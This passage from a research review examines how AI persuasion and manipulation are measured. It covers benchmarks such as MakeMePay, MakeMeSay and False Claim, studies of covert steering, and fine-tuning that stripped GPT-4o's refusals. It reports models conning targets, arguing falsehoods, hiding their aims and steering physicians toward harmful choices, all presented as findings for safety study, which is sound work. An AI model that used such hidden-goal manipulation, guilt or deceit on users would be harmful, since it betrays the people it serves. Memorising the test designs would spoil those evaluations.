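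### Whether a model tries at all

Unlike these tests, which all score whether persuasion succeeds, *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) scores whether a model attempts it. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 statements in six groups, from harmless facts and opinions through controversial issues and conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as violence. The test instructs the model to persuade a user to believe each statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed. GPT-4o also judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and a separate tool identifies refusals.

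This design counts failed attempts because an argument for joining a terrorist group that doesn't persuade one simulated user might persuade someone else, and researchers can't ethically test it on people. The evaluator's decisions matched the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time.

Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On the harmful ones, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o tried on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered helping with harmful acts better than persuading people to commit them.

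The eval counts both a gentle suggestion and a relentless campaign as an attempt. Kowal and colleagues tried to measure intensity by telling models how strongly to persuade, on a 100-level scale, and having the evaluator estimate the level. For GPT-4o, the evaluator was right about 2% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. An exact match is a strict standard, since an estimate of 84 for a message written at 85 counts as an error. But the evaluator also kept giving the same few values, such as 85, whatever the true level, so small differences between its scores meant little.

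### What each test fixes

The table below codes the tests by their published rules. "Free" means that the rules neither require something nor forbid it.

| Test | Aim | Falsehoods | Pressure | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-change conversation | Depends on the study | Free | Free | Change in agreement, compared with a control group |
| ChangeMyView | Open | Free | Free | Raters' grades, compared with those of human replies |
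| Political messages | Open | Free | Free, and some prompts ask for disparagement | Share of comparisons won |
| MakeMePay | Request open, con hidden | Free, though the role invites them | Free | Payments and dollars |
| MakeMeSay | Hidden | Free | Free, but likely to give the game away | Games where the target says the word and can't identify it |
| Charm Offensive | No aim beyond rapport | Free | Free | Participants' feelings about the chatbot |
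| Hidden Agenda | Hidden behind a cover story | Free | Free | Share of people who take the action |
| Money Talks | Open | Free | Free | Pounds donated |
| Web of Lies | Free | Required in half the conversations | Free | Change in belief and confidence |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Free | Free, but some statements are false | Free | Whether a message tries to persuade |

None of these tests forbids or scores pressure, so a model that gets a donation by bullying can score the same as one that gets it by explaining where the money goes. Web of Lies is the only test that controls whether the model argues for something false, and MakeMeSay is the only one in which the model must keep its aim unnoticed to win. Hidden Agenda also has the model hide its aim, but a participant who notices it and clicks the link anyway still counts as a success.

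### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

If all these tests measured one ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) checked this in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* by running nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. GPT-4.1-mini played any simulated target a test needed, and GPT-4o did any judging.

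They sorted the tests into rational persuasion and manipulation, using definitions close to those of Jones and Bergen. A test counts as manipulation if its goal requires manipulating the target.

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Raise a target's support for a claim about society or politics | Rational | 0.90 |
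| Rationale | Justify preferring one debate argument to another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant target into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a target to say a codeword unnoticed | Manipulation | 0.58 |
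| MakeMePay | Con a target out of money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Manipulation | Not calculated |

The scores come in different units, such as dollars and win rates, so the researchers compared rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

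Here d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings, and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1.

The correlation between rankings averaged 0.25 across pairs of tests. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's positions in two rankings typically differ by 5.3 places (root mean square). In two random orders they would typically differ by 6.1 places, so a model's rank on one test helps only a little to predict its rank on another. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another.

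Random noise explains little of the low agreement between tests. Noise can lower agreement by making a test's rankings inconsistent, so the researchers repeatedly split each test's items in half and checked whether the halves ranked the models alike. Eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, partly because of a limit on message length. Correcting for noise raises the average agreement among the other eight only from 0.25 to 0.29.

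The choice of models matters more. Allowing for it gives a range from 0.00 to 0.50, so a different fifteen models might have shown no agreement or a moderate amount. Most of the agreement came from weak models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. The average agreement was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five strongest, which they reached through the developers' services. An estimate from five models is very rough, but these are the models whose order people most want to know.

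Agreement between tests seemed to depend on the type of task. The five rational-persuasion tests agreed with one another at 0.56, or a typical difference of about four places. The three reliable manipulation tests showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the rational-persuasion tests (0.06). Agreement did not clearly depend on how a test measured success, such as by a judge's grade or the target's own report.

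There is little evidence that rational persuasion is one skill and manipulation several. MakeMeSay requires concealment, False Claim requires falsehood and MakeMePay lets a con artist use any tactic, so each may draw on a different skill. But the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping eight tests, enough that some grouping was likely to look good by chance, and none was significant after correction for the number of tries. The gap between rational persuasion and manipulation had a p-value of 0.036 before correction and 0.39 after.

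The labels also describe a test's goal, not what models do to reach it. Benign Request counts as rational persuasion because a model could succeed honestly, yet its prompt offers fifteen manipulative strategies. A model might score high on it by giving good reasons or by appealing to guilt.

### Ability and willingness

Models also refuse some tasks, and a refusal in these tests counts as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. A score therefore mixes ability, how well a model persuades when it tries, with willingness, whether it tries when asked. If a declined task never persuades anyone, then

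score = willingness × ability

where willingness is the share of tasks the model attempts and ability is its success rate on those.

Most models rarely refused outright, but a few refused whole tests. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and it and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Excluding refusals and empty replies instead of scoring them as zero raised the average agreement between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from excluding Claude-Fable-5.1's refusals in MakeMeSay.

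OpenAI's own models don't refuse to play MakeMeSay. In the GPT-4.5 report, OpenAI didn't plot versions without safety training for this test because refusals weren't an issue. It explained in the earlier o1 report that asking a model to play a game isn't against its policies. So the same test can measure mainly ability in one company's models and mainly willingness in another's.

False Claim gives a model a question and a wrong answer, and asks it to write one paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. The model does this for 120 questions using eleven strategies, such as citing authorities or claiming that everyone agrees. The target reads each paragraph and then answers the question. The score is the share of the target's answers that contain the falsehood, so it can hide how much the result depends on the model's willingness to do the task.

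GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused this task openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. If such corrections count as refusals, the refusal rate ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B to 84% for Claude-Fable-5.1. Models that refused more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.81.

When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the falsehood, the models' ranking changed completely. GPT-5.6-Sol convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. False Claim had seemed to measure almost the opposite of persuasiveness, but its average agreement with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38, which was higher than the tests' average agreement before the rescoring.

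GPT-5.6-Sol argued as asked in about 36% of its paragraphs and had a success rate of 91%, so its score is roughly 0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 0.33. A model as compliant as EXAONE with the median success rate would score 0.88 × 0.63 ≈ 0.55. The second model would look far more dangerous on the published scale, although it lies less convincingly.

The 91% is also an imperfect measure of ability, because models didn't write every paragraph as asked, and the falsehoods written by a model that avoids most of them may be the easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only questions and strategies that every model attempted, or versions of the models from before their safety training. Usually only developers have access to those versions.

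When the bank wants its AI adviser to push a fund, the adviser's refusal to invent returns protects customers only while it lasts. Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training designed to remove its safeguards, and its refusal rate on harmful topics fell from 9–39%, depending on the topic, to 2% or less. A low score caused by lack of skill would be harder to raise this way.

Propensity is how often a model uses a tactic under given instructions. Measuring it can show what a model does when nobody asks it to manipulate, which measuring ability or willingness cannot. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses when their instructions explicitly steered the model towards them, and in 8.8% when the instructions did not.

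### General capability

Persuasion tests can also agree because generally more capable models score higher on all of them. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each model two benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, and averaged the results into a capability score. Subjective Opinion had a 0.90 correlation with that score, higher than its correlation with any other persuasion test.

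To find out what the tests share beyond capability, the researchers used partial correlations, which remove the part of each ranking that capability predicts. For tests x and y and capability c,

ρ(xy without c) = (ρxy − ρxc ρyc) / √((1 − ρxc²)(1 − ρyc²))

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had a correlation of 0.56. Capability accounts for all of it, because their correlations with capability were 0.90 and 0.63, and the product of those is about 0.57. Controlling for capability raised the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat from −0.11 to 0.39. The more capable models declined to write a larger share of False Claim's paragraphs, which had hidden a similarity between the two tests.

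Across all eight reliable tests, controlling for capability lowered the average agreement from 0.25 to 0.15 and shrank the gap between rational persuasion and manipulation by about two-thirds. Leaving out refusals shrank the gap by a similar amount. Much of the apparent division between two kinds of persuasion may therefore be a division between tasks that capable models do and tasks that they decline. MakeMeSay is consistent with this, since it demands more concealment than any other test in the set but correlates with capability at 0.58, the same as Rewrite Text, which demands none.

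These results all come from simulated targets, and a language model may be swayed by arguments that would bore a person or fail to react to tricks that a person would resent. The researchers reran two of the tests with a different model as the target and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, but this shows only that the two models respond similarly. They could check the judge against human verdicts for just one test, Rationale, where it agreed with people 77% of the time. Using the same target and judge throughout should, if anything, have made the tests agree more. It is still unknown whether experiments on people would rank the fifteen models more consistently.

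### From one kind of manipulation to another

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement among tests that they had designed together. They tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In each setting, they varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the rewards (from none to high) and the difficulty of succeeding honestly (from easy to hard).

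In one setting, similar to the case of the bank's adviser, a model has a file of a product's true features and known defects and tries to sell the product to a scripted buyer, who asks five factual questions. The score is the share of the model's answers that are misleading or false. In a bargaining game, the score is how often a model overstates the goods' value to it by more than 10%. In a debate, the score is how often a model arguing the false side moves a panel of AI jurors at least ten points toward that side. A fourth setting is a village whose members can pay into a common fund or keep their tokens, and a fifth is a committee in which one member secretly favours a candidate.

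When Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in these five settings with manipulation permitted, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairwise correlations were negative. The model that ranked as most manipulative in the debate ranked as least manipulative in the sales setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld 99.7% of its tokens in the village but gave the buyer misleading or false answers only 19% of the time.

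Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but their evidence does not establish this. They tested only six models, so a single rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.45, and most of the individual correlations could easily be due to chance. The scores also cover very different conduct, such as lying to a buyer and hoarding tokens, so low agreement between them is unsurprising. A villager who keeps its tokens is selfish but may not have influenced anyone. The committee score comes from a private rating that the biased member gives before the discussion starts, when it could not yet have swayed the others.

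The researchers also found that the main influence on the models' scores varied by setting. In the selling, debating and committee tasks, scores depended mostly on how hard it was to succeed honestly. In the bargaining game they depended mostly on the penalty for lying, and in the village on the instructions. Grok 4 kept back none of its tokens when the instructions forbade manipulation and 96% when they permitted it. The researchers then correctly predicted that instructions would also matter more than difficulty in a sixth setting, where a model sorts a user's email under a hidden order to bury certain topics. A test that varies only the instructions might therefore find large differences in one setting and almost none in another.

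*CogManip* (2026) suggests that more capable models manipulate more, whereas the most capable models in the nine-test comparison often declined to. An AI judge scored thirteen models for their use of fifteen manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios, and added up the fifteen scores. Four models averaged above 30, and all four were among the five with the highest scores on a public leaderboard of general quality. The other model in that top five, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest general score but didn't average above 30, so high capability doesn't always come with a high manipulation score. Because the total combines fifteen strategies, two models can both score 30 while one relies on threats and the other on lies.

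## How intensity is measured

A persuasion attempt can be "strong" because it uses high-pressure wording, presents a lot of material, or changes the target's mind a great deal. For example, the bank's adviser might tell the saver that waiting lets her children down, calmly give her forty facts about the fund, or raise her rating of how likely she is to buy from 30 to 60. Pressure and material make up the intensity of the attempt, while the change in the saver's rating is its persuasive effect.

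| Meaning of "strong" | Where researchers look | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the wording | The transcript | Label the tactics, or rate how hard each message pushes |
| Amount of material | The transcript | Count words, messages or factual claims |
| Size of the effect | The target | Compare the change in belief or behaviour with that of a control group |

### Pressure in the wording

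Researchers usually score pressure by tactic coding, in which a person or a language model reads each message and picks a label from a list. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) applied this method to 1,017 conversations in which one online worker asked another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Three language models each labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages, choosing from 41 persuasion strategies and nine labels for ordinary talk such as greetings.

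The models often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of models. All three chose the same label for only 34.1% of messages. One model found guilt in 104 conversations and the other two found it in 35 and 36, so changing the judge could triple a persuader's measured guilt rate. Only 16 conversations were marked for guilt by all three models.

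Tactic counts can also reflect how the target behaved. People donated in 32.7% of the conversations where the main model detected appeals to guilt and in 56.0% of the others. The appeals may have backfired, or persuaders may have turned to them once they sensed a refusal coming. Petrova and colleagues checked when the appeals first appeared. The donation rate was 45.9% when they came early and 15.6% when they came late, and only late appeals differed reliably from no appeals. Some of the pressure in these transcripts was probably a response to resistance.

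A label also records only that a tactic occurred, so someone has to rate how hard a message pushes. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings for messages in which a simulated user tries to make an AI model change its answer to a question. Messages of each type differed only in the one clause that applied the pressure. Four people who didn't know the study's design rated how much pressure each message put on its recipient.

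The average of the four ratings had a reliability of 0.966, where 1 is perfect. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a single rater:

r₁ = r₄ / (4 − 3r₄) = 0.966 / (4 − 2.898) ≈ 0.88

This is much better than the agreement on tactic labels, and far better than the result on the 100-level scale, where Kowal and colleagues' AI evaluator did little better than chance. But the researchers wrote these messages to differ almost only in strength. Raters would probably agree less about a real sales conversation, where guilt, flattery and facts appear in the same paragraph.

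Basta and colleagues rated the pressure separately, so they could test whether more pressure worked better. It made no clear difference for most of the seven models. One model, Ministral 14B, gave in more often to stronger messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro gave in less often, with each extra point of rated pressure cutting the odds by about half (e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52). Citing a textbook the model couldn't consult was more effective, making five of the seven more likely to give in than plain disagreement did.

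These targets were AI models, which may not find refusing unpleasant, so the result may not hold for people. The rated scale also covers several different qualities, since messages became stronger through blunter disagreement in one set, higher claimed expertise in another and a more specific source in a third. Claimed expertise gives the target a reason to believe the speaker, whereas bluntness mostly makes disagreeing awkward.

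Another approach is to count words that express conviction. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with humans who earned money by steering quiz-takers towards a given answer. Quiz-takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans, and the researchers suggested that Claude's more confident language was the reason.

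That explanation didn't hold up in the later study of debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer boosters and maximisers (words such as "definitely" and "completely") and fewer hedges than the human persuaders it beat. Adjusting for all three kinds of word didn't reduce AI's lead.

### Amount of material

Words and messages are easy to count, but factual claims take more work because a program has to pick out each checkable statement. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims this way in the debater study, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. Besides the champion debaters, the human persuaders included ordinary online workers, who moved people's political attitudes by 4.7 points relative to the control group; professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who moved them by 6.9; and the winners of a persuasion tournament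 among 1,154 online workers, who moved them by 7.2. AI did better than all of them.

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and AI.

Forty-three human debaters first came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see how much each of their old conversations had moved the other person. The tool could also show them what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

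The researchers also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, leaving an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the restricted AI had as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so the number of turns doesn't explain the drop.

The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People who talked with the restricted AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 11.8 points lower out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

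This is good evidence that the amount of material matters, but the number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase from about 3.0 to about 4.6, and tied with an AI that made about 12. A roughly threefold increase from 12 claims to 37 came with 4.2 more points for the AI, yet the 2.6-fold difference between the debaters' 4.6 claims and the AI's 12 came with none. The debaters must have had some other advantage that made up for making fewer claims. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

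Persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways too. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by randomly assigning prompts and comparing each prompt's average number of claims with its average persuasive effect. But a prompt that asks for more facts may also change a model's tone.

Measured intensity also depends on whether claims are counted per word or per conversation. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (294 words per reply over 6.5 turns) and made one claim for every 52 words. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and made one claim for every 29 words, so its claims were denser, but it made only about a third as many. A claim count is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the conversation.

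Researchers also can't infer how many claims a model will make from its instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt and 60 political positions from the 2025 study. It counted 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The most likely reason is that the model was newer, though nobody ran the two models side by side. If next year's adviser sells more of the fund with the same prompt, the reason may simply be that it makes more claims.

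It is debatable whether a large amount of material puts pressure on anyone. Thirty-seven claims might inform the saver, or they might come too fast for her to think of objections. When people change their minds without much thought, the change tends not to last, so if AI had been overwhelming people, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is weak evidence that the material did more than overwhelm people. It is also a reason to report the amount of material and the pressure as two numbers, because a patient lecture and a short threat could get the same score on a single scale of intensity.

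### What the size of the effect depends on

The same transcript can produce very different persuasive effects, so the effect is not a reliable measure of intensity, even though developers and regulators care most about results.

How well an argument persuades depends on who reads it, in what context and with what prior views. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives this as the reason automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies but can't show how well they work. The speaker's team therefore relies on randomised trials. In the debater study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with fairly high agreement. Some of that difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

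The choice of outcome matters at least as much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But its effects on attitudes showed no correlation with its effects on actions, and supplying information increased its effects on attitudes with no sign of increasing its effects on actions. An adviser that ranks as the strongest at changing savers' opinions of a fund might rank much lower at getting them to buy it.

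The donation experiment in the debater study also measured an action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The experiment tested only one set of instructions for the AI, so it can't show whether those facts accounted for the difference.

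The effects of a conversation also fade over time, even though its transcript, and therefore its intensity, stays the same. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points months later. When the donors got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

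Even with the target, outcome and timing fixed, the size of an effect wouldn't show how much pressure was used. Forceful wording can provoke reactance, so an adviser that moves savers by only 5 points could be applying too little pressure or too much.

Targets' ratings of how hard the persuader pushed are an imperfect measure of intensity, because they may depend on whether the persuader succeeded. After the donation conversations, participants rated their partner on seven techniques thought to encourage giving, including building up commitment step by step and making people expect to regret refusing. They rated AI above the canvassers on all seven. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A rater who sees only the transcript wasn't the target of the persuasion, so doesn't have that bias.

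### Manipulative cues in the Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's conduct and its effect separately in experiments on public policy, finance and health. In the policy task, people considered a proposal such as ending the tax break for private schools. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements.

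Each participant was in one of three groups. Two groups talked with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them in an assigned direction. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, which were eight tactics such as appeals to guilt and false promises ("explicit steering"). For the other, they gave the model only the goal and an instruction not to deceive ("non-explicit steering"). The third group read flip cards with arguments for the assigned direction. A language model judged which replies contained the cues.

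Asking the model to manipulate raised the share of replies with cues from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the effects differed much less. The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those whose first answer opposed the assigned direction.

| Domain | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

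The explicit-steering group showed a reliably larger effect than the other AI group only in health. The researchers also measured whether people's existing views strengthened, whether they agreed to take a further step such as signing a petition, and whether they put money behind their choice. Three of the twelve comparisons between the AI groups showed a reliable difference, all in beliefs rather than actions.

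*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in financial decisions. People shifted towards a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with a neutral agent and 61.4% with a manipulative one. Giving the manipulative agent explicit strategies made no useful difference (59.6%).

The gap between propensity and effect is clearest in public policy, where the cue rate tripled but none of the four outcomes changed reliably. The researchers counted cues only in that domain because they had checked the judge only on policy conversations. In health the effects did differ, but without a cue count it is impossible to say whether cues were responsible. The health results also depend heavily on the control group. The flip cards in that task looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made the chatbot look weaker by comparison.

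Several things could explain why more cues didn't produce more change in the policy task. About 70% of replies under explicit steering contained no cue, so the two groups may have had fairly similar conversations. Cues may also have replaced useful facts, in which case the effects of more pressure and less information could have cancelled out. The cue rate can't show whether this happened because it doesn't measure how much information a reply contains. The questionnaire also had no question about whether the chatbot felt pushy. The closest question was whether it repeated itself, and average answers in the policy task were 3.27 out of 5 with explicit steering and 3.22 without.

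Different cues may also have worked in opposite directions, and adding them all together would hide this. People were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model was promoting in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned another group ("othering") or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

These are correlations, though, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The model, like the fundraisers, may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Testing whether guilt reduces persuasion would require randomly assigning which conversations contain it.

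### Recoding the cues

The two AI groups also differed in both pressure and deceptiveness, because the researchers asked one model to use cues that include false promises and told the other not to deceive. The list of cues mixes properties too. The table below sorts the eight cues by what their published definitions require.

| Cue | Puts pressure on the target? | Involves a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
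| Appeal to guilt | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Social conformity pressure | Yes | Not necessarily |
| False urgency or scarcity | Yes | Implied by the name but not required by the definition |
| Appeal to fear | Yes | Yes, an exaggerated or invented danger |
| False promises | Little, since they tempt and do not threaten | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | Little, since the attack is on someone else | Often, since the blame is unfair |
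| Doubt in the target's environment | Little | Only if the doubts are unfounded |
| Doubt in the target's own perception | Some | Often, as in gaslighting |

Guilt and conformity are mostly pressure, and false promises are mostly deceit. The other cues are harder to classify. False urgency is defined as pressing someone to act by stressing a short time limit or scarcity, so a judge following the definition could flag a real deadline. Fear, othering and guilt were the most frequent cues in the study, and only guilt clearly belongs to one property. The 30.3% figure therefore can't show how much explicit steering made the model pushier and how much it made it less truthful.

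Researchers could separate pressure from deceit by rating how unpleasant or disadvantageous each flagged passage makes refusal, on a scale from 0 to 3, and separately recording whether it states or implies anything false. Raters need only the transcript to score pressure, but they usually need to check facts to identify deceit. If the adviser tells the saver that the fund closes on Friday, the statement might score 2 for pressure whether or not it is true, but it counts as deceit only if the fund stays open. "You are certain to double your money" would score 0 for pressure and count as deceit.

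Two models could each produce cues in 30 of 100 replies, a cue rate of 30%. The first might use guilt trips in 20 replies and invented deadlines in 10, and the second false promises in 20 and invented deadlines in 10. Invented deadlines involve both pressure and deceit, so they count towards both rates after recoding. The first model then has pressure in 30% of its replies and deceit in 10%, and the second has pressure in 10% and deceit in 30%. A developer would need to fix different things in the two models.

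Measuring the intensity of fear appeals separately from their deceptiveness requires a broader definition of fear appeals. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear only when the model exaggerates or invents a danger, so their cue always involves deceit and excludes frightening truths. *The Hidden Puppet Master* defines its fear tactic as highlighting a danger or loss to bias a decision, without requiring exaggeration. It also lists guilt, shame and following the crowd as separate tactics. With its broader definition of fear, a judge could score the pressure in every frightening passage and leave its truth to the fact-check. Researchers could then see whether people resist all appeals to fear or only exaggerated ones.

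Recoding can't recover the effect of covertness, because the model's goal was hidden in both AI groups. The flip cards can't substitute for a chatbot that announces its goal, because they are fixed text and can't answer questions. Measuring the effect of covertness would require two more groups that use this kind of chatbot with the same two sets of instructions.

The new scores would also depend on how accurate the judge is. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance), and they agreed with laypeople no more than chance (−0.046). Some of this disagreement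 may come from asking people to decide whether a reply is guilt-tripping or gaslighting, when they might agree more readily on how forceful it is.

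## How covertness is measured

A rater can judge pressure from a transcript, but covertness depends on what the target doesn't know, which her replies may not reveal. For example, a saver might ask a bank's AI adviser the same polite questions whether or not she has noticed that it is trying to influence her. Researchers therefore have to question the target or find a reader who can stand in for her. They also have to decide which facts she would need to know for the attempt at persuasion to count as open.

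### Four things an attempt can hide

| Layer | What the saver may not know | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The adviser is a language model and not an employee | Were you talking with a person or a program? |
| Aim | It is trying to get her to buy something | Did the adviser want you to choose a particular option? |
| Interest | The bank earns a yearly fee from this fund | Who gains if you buy it? |
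| Technique | It mentions her children because she said she worries about them | What did the adviser do to influence you? |

The saver can know some of these facts without the others. The label "I am an AI assistant" at the top of the chat reveals only the source. If she learns about the fee, she will probably guess the aim too, since few people expect neutral advice from someone on commission. But she can know the aim without knowing the interest, because an adviser that openly urges her to buy may just seem enthusiastic. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as a person's unawareness of how a system is trying to change her, which on a narrow reading covers only the technique.

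A persuasive technique can stay hidden even when everything else is in the open. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people respond to chatbot replies containing "dark patterns", which are design tricks that steer users. Most participants quickly sensed that excessive flattery was insincere and became alert when the assistant drew personal conclusions from earlier conversation. But they expected an assistant to be nice and agree with them, so they had little reason to question it when it did. If a reply contained the information they wanted, they often missed the subtle persuasion or didn't mind it. A measure of covertness needs to separate these two responses, because someone who doesn't mind the persuasion has still noticed it.

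### What the instructions hide and what people miss

*Instructed covertness* is what a model is told to hide, and *achieved covertness* is what its targets fail to notice. Anyone with the prompt can check instructed covertness, but it doesn't determine achieved covertness, because a model may reveal an aim it was told to hide, and people may miss an aim that nobody tried to hide. In the shopping experiment *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), telling the model to hide its intent cut the share of people who detected the steering from about 18% to 9.5%, so most people missed it even without that instruction.

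Many studies described as having a hidden aim fall between these two cases. The researchers give the model a goal without telling the participant, but they may not tell the model to keep the goal secret. If the saver asks whether the bank profits from her choice, one model might admit it and another might dodge the question, so readers need to know which instructions the model had.

Separating instructed covertness from achieved covertness also helps with Klenk's objection about the saver who misses a trick and the saver who spots it. Instructed covertness is the same for both savers. Achieved covertness is a rate across many people, so it can differ between groups without changing the description of what the adviser did.

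### Asking the target

The simplest way to measure achieved covertness is to ask people afterwards whether the AI tried to influence them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this question can prompt a yes, because people tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests. A saver who never doubted her adviser may start to wonder once a researcher asks whether it was steering her. People can also be wrong about what a system did, and even its designers may not fully understand its behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly people understand the system instead, but a saver could understand language models well and still not know about the fee.

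A vaguer question is less leading, but its answers are harder to interpret. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians work through cases in their own field with help from an AI. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one steering towards harmful decisions and the other towards correct ones. Physicians' decisions were harmful 49% of the time with the harmful steering and 2% with the correct steering. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something, but only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. The detection rate is therefore about 26% if any sense of oddness counts and about 1% if only a suspicion of steering does. The 26% may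 include physicians who just thought the model was bad at medicine.

Asking people to name the direction of the steering is a stricter test than asking whether they noticed any. Participants in the shopping experiment were asked whether they had noticed any bias and then which products the model had promoted. In OpenAI's MakeMeSay game, the target similarly tries to guess the codeword. A vague sense of unease isn't enough to answer such a question correctly, but people can still guess right by luck. If the model promoted one of four funds, a quarter of people guessing at random would name it.

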